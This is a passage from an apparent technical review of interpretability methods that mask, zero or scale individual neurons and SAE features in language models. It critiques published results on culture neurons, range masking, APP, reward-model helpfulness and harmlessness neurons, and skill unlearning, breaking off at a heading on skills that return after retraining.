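Learning masks takes a lot of compute. Training the masks for one fact took about 10 hours, and the 437 facts in the three main models took about 2,200 GPU hours. Calculating the scores for the selector audit took less than 15 GPU minutes per model. Training makes sense for a few important targets, or to check whether a faster score has missed a better set of neurons.

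### Subtracting one set from another

If a target overlaps with something the researcher wants to keep, another option is to find neurons for both and subtract one set from the other. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, did this to separate culture from language. They used LAPE, the selector that picks neurons active mainly on one language. Let p_k be the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron's gate value is above zero. Then

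q_k = p_k / (sum of p over all languages)

LAPE = −Σ q_k log q_k

The result is an entropy, which is low when most of the activity is in one language. With six languages, a neuron active on 40% of Danish tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other five languages scores 0.82. The highest possible score is 1.79, for a neuron that is equally active in all six languages. The selector uses how often a neuron is active, but not how strongly it is active or whether it affects the output.

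Namazifard and Galke calculated this score on Wikipedia articles in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They then calculated it on texts about the six associated cultures, including proverbs, survey answers about values, and literature. In each case they kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. For each culture, they removed the neurons that were also in the set for its language. On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained.

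They silenced the neurons left after subtraction and measured perplexity on culture texts not used to choose the neurons. Subtraction had removed a large share of the neurons, but in Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the rest still produced about 76.3% of the perplexity increase from silencing the whole culture set. Perplexity on other cultures' texts changed little, and silencing random sets of similar size had a negligible effect.

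Silencing the removed neurons alone would not necessarily cause exactly the other 23.7% of the damage. It might cause less if some of them can replace neurons that remain, or more if the effects overlap.

The evidence that the remaining neurons represent culture and not language is weaker. Texts about a culture are largely in that culture's language, so a selector that compares them will also find language neurons. Subtraction removes only those that made the 1% cutoff on Wikipedia. A neuron for Danish spelling that narrowly missed this cutoff could remain among the supposedly pure culture neurons, and silencing it would raise perplexity on Danish culture texts, just as silencing a culture neuron would. Researchers could test for this by silencing the remaining neurons and running the model on English texts about Denmark and on Danish texts with little cultural content. Worse performance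 on the English texts would support the claim about culture, while worse performance on the Danish ones would suggest that language neurons remain.

### How large to make the mask

The simplest rule is to select a fixed share of neurons. This makes masks easy to compare, but it selects the same number of neurons regardless of how many are connected to the target. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 1% rule selects 4,588 neurons for the six cultures together, and would do so even if the scores were pure noise. A share that suits one target can also be too small for another. Across the four models in the refusal experiments, the best masks for hate and crime contained 1% to 2% of the rows, while those for legal requests contained 5% to 15%.

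A threshold on the score lets the number of selected neurons vary with the target. Zheng and colleagues, for example, required a standardised difference of more than 0.8. The same threshold can mean different things for different selectors and models, so researchers need a way to set it. One option is to shuffle the labels on the prompts, recalculate the scores and see how high they go by chance. The threshold must be strict because models have so many neurons. If chance alone puts 0.1% of the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B above it, the mask will contain about 459 neurons selected by chance.

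The distribution of scores can also show roughly how large a mask needs to be. Eswar and colleagues counted the rows whose contrast C_i was above 0.5 or below −0.5. Hate had the largest share of these rows, followed by crime, adult content, medical and legal requests. Targets with fewer such rows needed larger masks, so a researcher could use this count to predict which targets will be hard to change without broad damage.

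A stopping rule based on side effects comes closest to what a researcher wants to know. For refusal, Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of mask size and λ and chose

the combination with the most refusals of harmful requests

subject to: refusals of harmless requests ≤ 10%, and perplexity ≤ 100

Such a rule can accept masks that damage the model if its limits are too loose. The perplexity limit of 100 is several times the unedited model's perplexity, and some medical and legal masks passed with perplexities of 40 to 52 even though the model could no longer solve school maths problems. Setting limits relative to the unedited model and including tests of abilities close to the target would be safer.

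The researchers also chose the best combination using the same prompts they reported results on. The best of 36 results is likely to include some luck, so the reported refusal rates are probably a little too high. Neighbouring combinations usually came within about 10 to 20 percentage points of the best one, so the effect is not due to chance. Using separate prompts to score the neurons, choose the mask size and report the result would avoid this inflation.

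A stopping rule can lead to different mask sizes for different targets. In Zheng and colleagues' personality results, a minimum fluency of 9 would allow the 3% mask for agreeableness, where fluency was 9.42, but not for extraversion, where it fell to 5.16. Because neurons may be redundant, the search should also continue past sizes that have no effect on the target, as long as the side effects stay within the limits.

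## Changing a neuron partly or only on some inputs

Two interventions can use the same mask and disturb the model to very different degrees. One might set the chosen neurons to zero on every input, while the other halves them, and only when the target seems to be present. Mask size is the same for both, so researchers also need to know how much each neuron changes. One simple measure is the squared change, averaged over ordinary inputs and added up over neurons:

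breadth = Σ_i average of (ĥ_i − h_i)²

This is small if the intervention changes few neurons, changes them slightly or changes them rarely.

### The replacement value

Suppose a neuron has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a researcher replaces its activation with a fixed value b. The average squared change is

average of (b − h)² = σ² + (μ − b)²

The first part comes from removing the neuron's variation. It is the same for every fixed value, since a neuron that never changes gives later layers no information about the input. The second part depends only on how far b is from the neuron's usual level. A neuron that always stays between 4.9 and 5.1 carries little information, but zeroing it removes about 5v_i from a sum that has always included that amount. The model may get worse as a result, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron was important.

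The table compares four replacement values for a neuron with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Replacement value | Average squared change |
|---|---|
| Zero | 26 |
| The neuron's mean | 1 |
| Resampled, from an unrelated input | 2 |
| Counterfactual, from a matched prompt | 0.2 |

A resampled value is normal for the neuron, but it varies independently of the original, so σ² counts twice. It also gives later layers information about the wrong text. A counterfactual value comes from a matched prompt, such as "The parent" instead of "The parents". The two activations are usually similar (the 0.2 assumes a correlation of 0.9), so the neuron changes mainly where the target affects it. However, ordinary text doesn't provide matched prompts.

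Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared fixed and resampled values, but not counterfactual ones. They replaced the values of a random half of the units that feed the attention blocks' output matrices. The table shows the percentage of the model's top predictions that were correct.

| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large |
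|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Resampled from random tokens | 27.5 | 26.1 | 24.8 |
| Resampled from generated text | 29.9 | 17.9 | 16.1 |

The three fixed values give results within four points of each other, probably because most of these units are centred near zero, which makes the three values nearly equal. Resampling does far more damage, even when the values come from generated text instead of random tokens. A value that is typical of a neuron can therefore still be harmful in the wrong context.

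The mean isn't always a safe choice. Some units in RoBERTa have two common values, and the mean can fall between them, at a value the unit rarely takes. A few extreme activations can also pull the mean away from the usual level. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) replaced 30% of the entries of the residual stream in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Zeroing them raised perplexity by about 5 or 6 points. Setting them to their means on Wikipedia text raised it by 7 to 9 points for entries chosen with encyclopedia categories, and by 21 to 23 points for entries chosen with news categories. The formula above predicts the opposite order, so trying more than one replacement value is worthwhile.

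### When zeroing raises accuracy on the target

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* that zeroing neurons can improve the ability it was meant to damage. They looked for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct associated with six emotions and four rhetorical devices, and kept the 1% with the highest selectivity scores. Zeroing these neurons raised accuracy in eight of the ten categories, by 1.2 points for fear up to 10.7 points for humour, and lowered it for surprise and sarcasm. The same eight categories improved on a second group of datasets, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

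The researchers suggest that redundant neurons in the model take over when the selected ones are silenced. But this would explain the gains in accuracy only if the redundant neurons worked better than the ones they replaced, because equally good substitutes would only restore accuracy to its original level.

One simpler explanation is that a neuron active on humorous text may push the model away from answering "humour", as some neurons suppress particular words. Zeroing may also have made the model more likely to give the target label. That would raise accuracy for humour if it counts only humorous sentences, since a model that called everything humorous would score 100%.

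The selection rule may be at fault too. If P_c is the share of tokens in category c on which a neuron is active, the published score is

H = −Σ P_c log P_c

and the neurons with the lowest scores are selected. LAPE, the language-neuron selector, first divides each share by the sum of the shares, but this formula doesn't. A neuron active on 0.1% of tokens in every emotion category therefore scores 0.04, while one active on 40% of anger tokens and 2% of the others scores 0.76. The first neuron ranks higher, although it doesn't distinguish between emotions at all. A neuron active on every token scores zero, the best possible result. If the code follows the formula, many of the selected neurons may have little to do with their category.

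The researchers' solution, adaptive masking, scales neurons down instead of zeroing them. It ranks neurons by the difference between their average activation on target and non-target sentences, and selects the top 10%. Adaptive masking lowered accuracy in all ten categories, by 4.3 to 14.3 points. This does not confirm the redundancy explanation, because the method also uses a different selection rule and ten times as many neurons. The researchers also adjust the selection threshold and strengthen the scaling if accuracy on a development set does not fall, so accuracy on similar test sentences would probably fall with almost any set of influential neurons.

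A fairer experiment would zero and scale the same neurons, compare the effects with those of changing randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, and report accuracy on every category. To test for redundancy, researchers could look for neurons that become more active when they silence the first set, then silence both sets together. If the second set was substituting for the first, accuracy should fall.

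This study's mean replacement is also unusual because it sets each selected neuron to the average of the layer's *other* neurons, which may be far from the neuron's own usual level. Accuracy rose in seven categories, but this is weak evidence of what replacing a neuron with its own mean would do.

### Intervening only within a range

Haider and colleagues propose changing a unit only when its activation is typical of the target. They collect its activations on examples of the target concept, calculate their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and define the range

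μ − τσ ≤ h ≤ μ + τσ

The intervention sets the activation h to zero when it falls inside the range and leaves it unchanged otherwise. A larger τ gives a wider range. Limiting the intervention to a range can help with a polysemantic neuron if its concepts produce different activation levels.

Suppose a neuron's activations follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 when the target is present and 2 when it is absent, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The table shows how many activations the intervention changes out of 1,000 with the target and 10,000 without it.

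| Range | Target activations changed | Non-target activations changed |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 (4 to 6) | 683 | 227 |
| τ = 1.5 (3.5 to 6.5) | 866 | 668 |
| τ = 2.5 (2.5 to 7.5) | 988 | 3,085 |
| Whole neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Widening the range from τ = 1.5 to τ = 2.5 includes another 122 target activations, but also another 2,417 non-target ones. Widening a single neuron's range therefore increases coverage but reduces specificity, as enlarging a mask does.

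Haider and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 when they varied τ for news topics. The model's accuracy before the intervention was 94.5%.

| τ | Accuracy on the target topic | Accuracy on other topics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90.2% | 94.5% |
| 1.5 | 68.3% | 93.4% |
| 2.4 | 61.3% | 93.1% |
| 4.5 | 59.7% | 88.0% |

Beyond 2.4 standard deviations, the target loses only another 1.6 points, while the other topics lose more than 5. The researchers chose 2.5 for their main experiments, a range that covers 98.8% of a normal distribution.

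### Range masking compared with whole-unit masking

The units in these experiments are entries of the residual stream in the second-to-last layer, not MLP neurons. The researchers ranked them by average absolute activation on the target concept and selected the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. They then measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on MMLU, which were 7.0 and 53% for the original model.

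| Categories used to choose units | Perplexity, whole unit | Perplexity, range | MMLU, whole unit | MMLU, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 12.8 | 8.0 | 51.0% | 53.3% |
| Emotions | 11.6 | 8.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 12.2 | 7.9 | 50.7% | 53.5% |

Restricting the intervention to a range removes about four fifths of the increase in perplexity. The MMLU differences are less convincing. In the more detailed results, MMLU scores always change in steps of half a point, which would be consistent with a test of 200 questions. If the test was that small, the apparent gain from 53% to 53.5% is one more correct answer.

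The two methods also differ in how accuracy changes as the mask grows. In GPT-2, accuracy collapsed once whole-unit masking covered more than about half the units, but declined gradually with range masking, even when the mask included every unit. A range mask over every unit can therefore do less damage than a whole-unit mask over far fewer units, if the range mask leaves most activations unchanged.

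Range masking can damage related concepts even when perplexity stays low. The ranges come from tokens at which the model is about to name a category, and activations in ordinary Wikipedia text may rarely fall inside them. Accuracy on the other categories in the same task is a harder test. For news topics in Llama, range masking lowered accuracy by 93.5 points on the target topic and by 48.4 points on the other topics. Whole-unit masking lowered accuracy on the other topics by 66.0 points, so range masking is better but still far from specific.

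Results were much better in GPT-2, which the researchers had fine-tuned for each task. For encyclopedia categories, range masking lowered accuracy by 78.2 points on the target category and 1.5 on the others, compared with 81.0 and 15.4 for whole-unit masking. Range masking also did well in Llama on narrower targets, such as predicting a particular pronoun. When the target was "they", it lowered accuracy by 61 points on that pronoun and 9 on the others, compared with 50 and 40 for whole-unit masking.

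### Changing activations less

Inside the range, researchers can also scale an activation down instead of removing it. Haider and colleagues' adaptive version makes the largest cut at the centre of the range:

ĥ = 0.5 × |h − μ| / (2.5σ) × h

In the example above, an activation of 5 becomes 0 and one of 2.5 becomes 1.25. This also makes the jump at the edge of the range smaller than with zeroing, where an activation of 2.49 stays the same but one of 2.51 becomes 0.

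The next table gives averages over 14 encyclopedia categories in Llama. Accuracy drops are in percentage points.

| Change | Applied to | On-target drop | Off-target drop | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | Whole unit | 99 | 91 | 5.2 |
| Set to zero | Range | 99 | 66 | 0.9 |
| Set to mean | Whole unit | 94 | 63 | 7.9 |
| Set to mean | Range | 94 | 41 | 0.5 |
| Scaled by a fixed factor | Whole unit | 71 | 32 | 3.2 |
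| Scaled by a fixed factor | Range | 70 | 23 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive scaling | Range | 69 | 19 | 0.5 |

Changing activations less makes an intervention much more specific. Replacing zeroing with adaptive scaling within the range reduces the off-target drop from 66 points to 19, but also reduces the on-target drop from 99 to 69.

The two measures of side effects sometimes rank methods differently. For whole units, replacing activations with the mean harms the other categories less than zeroing does, but results in higher perplexity.

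### Scaling by the probability of the concept

Range masking uses only the target's distribution, so it treats an activation the same way whether or not other concepts often produce it. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that accounts for the other concepts, called Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). APP uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that an activation came from the target.

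Let f(h | c) be the density of a unit's activations on concept c, meaning the height of its distribution at h. If all concepts are equally common, the probability of the target is

π(h) = f(h | target) / (sum of f(h | c) over all concepts)

APP then replaces the activation with

ĥ = (1 − π(h)) × h

provided h is within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean. Outside this range, where there are too few examples for a reliable estimate, h stays the same. The densities come from histograms, so they don't have to be bell curves.

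With the two bell curves from the earlier example, the results are:

| Original activation | Probability of target | After APP | After range masking, τ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5% | 2.38 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 50% | 1.75 | 0 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.05 | 0 |

APP reduces activations that clearly belong to the target almost to zero and barely changes those that probably don't. It can therefore use a wide activation range without the side effects of zeroing every activation in that range.

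The assumption that all concepts are equally common can make APP remove too much of an activation. In the earlier example, non-target activations are ten times as common as target ones. By Bayes' rule, an activation of 3.5 would then have a 9% chance of coming from the target rather than 50%, so the intervention should remove much less of it.

### Dense neurons and SAE features

Fereidouni and colleagues compared entries of the residual stream, which they call dense neurons, with SAE features. The table shows the effect of APP on Gemma-2-2B, with an SAE that has about 65,000 features, about 93 of them active at once. The drops are in percentage points, and "PPL" is the rise in perplexity.

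| Task | Dense, on-target | Dense, off-target | Dense, PPL | SAE, on-target | SAE, off-target | SAE, PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 27.6 | 5.1 | 0.57 | 58.1 | 27.8 | 0.34 |
| News topic | 35.6 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 62.4 | 2.2 | 0.23 |
| Emotion | 6.6 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 26.8 | 3.6 | 0.08 |
| Encyclopedia category | 12.6 | 1.3 | 0.08 | 41.1 | 1.2 | 0.11 |
| Named entity | 9.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 54.1 | 3.3 | 0.16 |

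APP affects the target much more when it acts on SAE features than on dense neurons, where its effect is often small and less than 7 points for emotions. The SAE's advantage is therefore mostly in coverage. Off-target drops are also larger with SAE features in four of the five tasks, rising from 5.1 to 27.8 points for parts of speech.

The researchers' main score is the on-target drop minus the off-target drop, so it rises with coverage as well as specificity. Across four SAEs, five tasks and two versions of this score, APP did better on SAE features than on dense neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while complete masking did so in only 19. Using SAE features therefore doesn't guarantee specificity if the intervention removes them completely. For parts of speech, for example, masking the chosen features in the 65,000-feature SAE lowered accuracy by 67.6 points both on the target and on everything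 else.

APP increased perplexity less than the four other methods in all 25 Gemma comparisons, although it acts on the whole layer and most of the other methods act on only 20% or 30% of the units. But it wasn't always the best at separating the target from other concepts. AURA, a simpler method, gives each unit one fixed scaling factor based on how well its activation distinguishes the target. It had the best difference in accuracy in 14 of the 25 comparisons.

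In the second model, an 8-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, APP again had a larger effect on the target with SAE features than with dense neurons in four of the five tasks. But perplexity rose by 1.3 to 7.1 with SAE features, compared with 0.03 to 0.27 with dense neurons. SAE reconstruction error probably can't explain most of the larger increases, because it should add about the same amount in every task. For this model, the better choice depends on whether the researcher cares more about removing the concept or preserving ordinary text.

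### Overlapping distributions and missing labels

Neither method can separate concepts that produce the same activations. Haider and colleagues measured how much the activation distributions for each pair of concepts overlap. For emotions in Llama-3.2-3B, only 4% of the overlaps were below a quarter, and 42% were above three quarters. For encyclopedia categories in GPT-2, 67% were below a quarter, which may help explain why range masking was much more specific there.

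When the distributions are identical, range masking changes nearly every activation, whether or not the target is present. APP also changes all of these activations, but by less. APP gives each of k concepts a probability of 1/k, so a unit unrelated to four news topics would lose a quarter of its activation within the range. If every unit lost the same share, the model's usual rescaling would undo the change, but units with more distinct distributions lose different amounts.

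Both methods need labelled examples of the target, and APP needs them for the alternatives too. The news dataset has 120,000 training examples, and the emotion dataset has 16,000. For pronouns and other narrow targets, Haider and colleagues used 400 examples per concept to rank units and estimate the ranges. Many targets, such as a tendency to deceive, have no comparable set of reliable labels.

The labels also determine what APP's probability means. If the only categories are world news, sport, business and science, the four probabilities must add up to 1 even when the input is a recipe. If the recipe's activation is closest to the science distribution, it will be classed as science. Adding a broad sample of other text as a fifth category would make the estimate more useful outside the news dataset.

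MLP neurons may need different ranges from the ones in these experiments. Haider and colleagues found roughly bell-shaped distributions in the residual stream, but a gated MLP neuron can be near zero on most tokens and strongly active on a few. A range based on the mean and standard deviation could then include many irrelevant values near zero. APP's histograms would represent this distribution better, if there are enough examples of the rare strong activations.

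Both methods also examine one unit at a time, so they can miss a concept that depends on a combination of units. Suppose neurons A and B are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the target is present when they have the same sign. Each neuron is then equally likely to be 1 or −1 whether or not the target is present, so neither neuron's distribution alone reveals the concept. APP would halve both neurons on every input. An intervention that checked both signs could change the neurons only when the target was present, but researchers would first have to find the pair and estimate its joint distribution.

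## Side effects of broad edits

Even small changes to carefully chosen neurons may damage abilities that researchers did not intend to change, and they can detect this only by testing those abilities. Results so far range from near-complete separation between grammar and arithmetic to heavy overlap between the neurons that two training goals depend on.

### Masks for language and for reasoning

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that abilities can be separated. The researchers assembled 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. For each task, they used pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". They then ranked the neurons with the same kind of paired score as Arora and colleagues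 and put the top 0.1% in that task's mask. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, this is about 1,769 of the 1,769,472 MLP neurons.

They then changed the neurons chosen for one task while the model worked on each of the other tasks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on other tasks in the same domain and on tasks in the other three domains. "Counterfactual" means that each neuron was set to the value it takes on the other prompt of the pair.

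| Domain of the mask | Counterfactual, same domain | Counterfactual, other domains | Mean, same domain | Mean, other domains | Zero, same domain | Zero, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.6 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

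All the masks did more damage inside their own domain than outside it, with every replacement value tested. The ratio of inside to outside damage depends heavily on that value. For language, it is 49 with counterfactual values but 12 with zeroing. For social reasoning, it is only 2.5 with zeroing.

Counterfactual replacement can miss some side effects. Suppose arithmetic depends on a grammar neuron whose activation stays near 5 in every sum. Replacing that activation with its value on "130 - 129 =", which is also about 5, changes almost nothing, so accuracy doesn't fall. Zeroing the neuron would reveal the dependence. This may be why the language masks did slightly less damage elsewhere with counterfactual values than with zeroing. In the other three domains, counterfactual values did more damage, probably because they push the model towards a particular wrong answer.

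The zeroing results are more relevant to a practical edit, which can't rely on matched prompts. Zeroing had very small side effects, but its effects on the target domain were also modest. Zeroing the neurons for one formal reasoning task lowered accuracy on other formal reasoning tasks by only 6.2 points. The off-target drop was nearly the same for all four domains, at 0.6 or 0.7 points, so it may simply result from zeroing any 1,769 influential neurons. A random mask of the same size would help test this.

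The researchers repeated the counterfactual experiment in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 points within a domain and by 2.5 points across domains. Formal reasoning has the most tasks and provides 380 of the 580 possible within-domain pairs, so it dominates the within-domain average. Giving the four domains equal weight lowers the within-domain drop to about 19 points, still about eight times the drop across domains.

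The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Across the six models, scores dropped by an average of 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 outside it, and the difference was not statistically significant. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, intervening on neurons chosen for other domains lowered social reasoning scores by 3.3 points, more than half the drop from intervening on neurons chosen for other social tasks.

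### The same masks made larger

The researchers also varied the mask size in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, again using counterfactual values. These results average the four domains equally.

| Share of neurons | Approximate number | Drop in the same domain | Drop in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 885 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 1,769 | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 17,695 | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
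| 5% | 88,474 | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Enlarging the mask from 1% to 5% adds 14.0 points of damage inside the domain and 10.4 points outside it, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. For the smallest mask, 0.1%, the ratio is nearly 13 to 1. The highest-ranked neurons therefore separate the domains best, and the good results at 0.1% do not show that a broad mask is safe.

In a free-form writing example with the largest masks, the researchers asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they zeroed the top 5% of neurons for language, the answer had grammatical errors but correct physics. When they zeroed the top 5% for physical reasoning, the grammar was sound but the physics was wrong. They had predicted this pattern, but the example covers only one question.

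### Goals that share neurons

Helpfulness and harmlessness are much harder to separate than grammar and arithmetic. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, studied reward models, whose scores for possible responses are used to train chat models. They trained three kinds of reward model from each of six small language models in the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families: one on helpfulness, one on harmlessness and one on both. They then zeroed the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation on the data for each goal.

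In the harmlessness model, the intervention lowered accuracy by about 12 points on harmlessness tests and raised it slightly on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness model, it lowered accuracy by about 7 points on helpfulness tests and raised it by about 5 on harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the neurons for one goal inhibit the other.

Individual scores suggest a simpler explanation. In the tests below, the reward model has to prefer one of two responses, so guessing earns 50%.

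| Test | Helpfulness model, before | Helpfulness model, after | Harmlessness model, before | Harmlessness model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | 0% | 14% | 96% | 72% |
| Refusing when it should refuse | 12% | 27% | 99% | 71% |
| Answering when it should answer | 91% | 70% | 6% | 33% |

High scores fell and low scores rose, and this pattern held for both models on all eight harmlessness tests. This would happen if the mask just made the scores less reliable, because a model that almost always prefers the wrong response can only improve when its preferences become more random. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the reward scores moved closer to zero after the edit. The neurons clearly matter for the reward, but the rise on the opposite goal is weak evidence that they inhibit that goal. Running the same tests after zeroing a layer-matched random set of neurons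 would help distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence for shared neurons is stronger. The sets for helpfulness and harmlessness had a Jaccard index of about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers. Two random sets, each containing 10% of the neurons and spread evenly over the model, would have an index of only about 5%. Much of the overlap, but not all of it, therefore arises because both sets are concentrated in the same layers.

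The researchers then divided the neurons into three groups and zeroed each group in the model trained on both goals.

| Neurons zeroed | Change on harmlessness tests | Change on helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Harmlessness only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

A Jaccard index of 50% implies about twice as many neurons in the shared group as in either of the others. This size difference could explain part of the difference on harmlessness tests, but probably not a drop more than eight times as large. Another likely cause is that the selector doesn't compare against other text, so generic neurons would end up in the shared group. Whatever these neurons do, someone trying to weaken only one goal must choose between a mask that damages both and one that barely affects either.

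Tanwar and Anatasova also copied the shared neurons' activations from the two single-goal models into the combined model. They scored each test +1 if both sets of activations moved the result in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.38 for random neurons, which suggests that the two goals use the shared neurons in conflicting ways. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which is little evidence of conflict.

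### Language neurons and the tasks done in that language

A mask for a language can also affect what the model does in that language. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tried to use language neurons to improve performance in languages with less training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of two tasks, then tested them in other languages. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In XQuAD, it answers questions about a passage.

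In the tests, the neurons for the target language were set to a fixed value, such as their average activation on Wikipedia articles in that language. The neurons were chosen with LAPE or with a second method based on each neuron's highest activations. Neither method produced a consistent improvement. With Llama and LAPE, the largest gain on XNLI was 0.4 points. Some edits did serious damage, including one that lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy on Vietnamese XNLI from 80.5% to 40.7%.

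Mondal and colleagues propose that the neurons also carry information about the task, and that setting them to a fixed value erases it. This loss cannot by itself explain all their results. In Mistral Nemo, accuracy on Vietnamese XNLI fell to 67.4% when they set one group of neurons to its average, but was 81.1%, slightly above the original, when they set the same group to its 90th percentile. Both edits erase all variation in the neurons, so the particular value must also matter.

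The zeroing experiments show how much the choice of test affects the result. The table covers the neurons selected with LAPE. The XQuAD score is exact match, the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

| Model and language | XNLI, before | XNLI, after | XQuAD, before | XQuAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.8 | 41 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0 | 74.4 | 38 | 23 |
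| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.2 | 39 | 13 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1 | 74.9 | 38 | 22 |

Zeroing also raised perplexity considerably. Mondal and colleagues conclude that this did not worsen task performance. That is true for XNLI, where the model chooses one of three labels, but zeroing LAPE neurons lowered XQuAD scores by 9 to 26 points in these four cases. With the second selector, zeroing had little effect on either task in most cases.

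Exact match can exaggerate the damage from an edit. Setting the Chinese neurons in Mistral Nemo to their average values lowered exact match on XQuAD from 47 to 24, but F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping text, fell only from 74.9 to 74.0. The answers probably still contained most of the right text but no longer matched the expected wording exactly.

### Removing a skill

People who want to remove a skill from a model, an aim known as unlearning, usually accept some damage in return for a large effect. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, developed an early neuron-level method called selective pruning. To remove programming ability, they scored each neuron by

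score = average |h_i| on code / (average |h_i| on general text + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They deleted the 2% of MLP neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores in the reduced model and repeated the process. The recalculation allows the method to find neurons that become more active after others disappear.

Researchers pruned OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, and measured how often its top prediction for the next token was correct. When accuracy on general text had fallen by 5% of its original value, accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%. When further pruning had reduced accuracy on code by 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20%. Code accuracy therefore fell about seven times as much as general accuracy in the first stage, but only about three times as much during the additional pruning.

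Pochinkov and Schoots also report that perplexity on code rose 64-fold while perplexity on general text doubled. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood, so a 64-fold rise adds six times as much to that average as a doubling does. A ratio of 6 is good, but less dramatic than the perplexity figures suggest. Doubling perplexity is also substantial damage, because it halves the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens.

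The result also depends on the target and the model. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. Pruning MLP neurons worked about twice as well as pruning attention units in OPT-1.3B, but no better in Pythia-1.4B.

Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, used selective pruning as a baseline and argue that deleting neurons harms a model's overall ability. Their first alternative, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's gate value only when that value is more typical of the skill to be removed than of the skill to be kept. Let μ_f and σ_f be the mean and standard deviation for the unwanted skill, and μ_r and σ_r those for the skill to keep. For a gate value v, the new value is

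v_new = μ_r − σ_r × (v − μ_f) / σ_f

If a neuron's value averages 5 for the unwanted skill and 2 for the retained skill, with a standard deviation of 1 for both, the method changes a value of 5 to 2 and a value of 6 to 1. Both new values are normal for the retained skill, but the higher original value becomes the lower new one. The method applies this change at random, with a probability that depends on how strongly the original value indicates the unwanted skill. Li and colleagues tested it on the 0.5%, 1.5% and 3% of neurons whose averages differed most between the two skills, and they describe it as only partly preserving overall ability.

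Their second method, Key Space Detection, leaves the neurons alone. It records the activations of a whole MLP layer on examples of the unwanted skill and draws a box around them:

μ_i − ασ_i < h_i < μ_i + ασ_i for every neuron i in the layer

If a new input falls inside the box, the model stops and returns a message saying the query is invalid. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box with α between 15 and 20 contained all the school maths problems in one dataset and none of the Python problems in another. Larger boxes began to include Python problems.

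For most skills Li and colleagues tested, this method lowered performance on the unwanted skill by more than 80% of its original level, and on other skills and MMLU by less than 10%. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so typical performance may be somewhat worse. The small side effects are unsurprising, because the method leaves the model unchanged for inputs outside the box. The skill remains in the weights, and anyone who controls the model can switch off the check.

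### Skills that return after retraining

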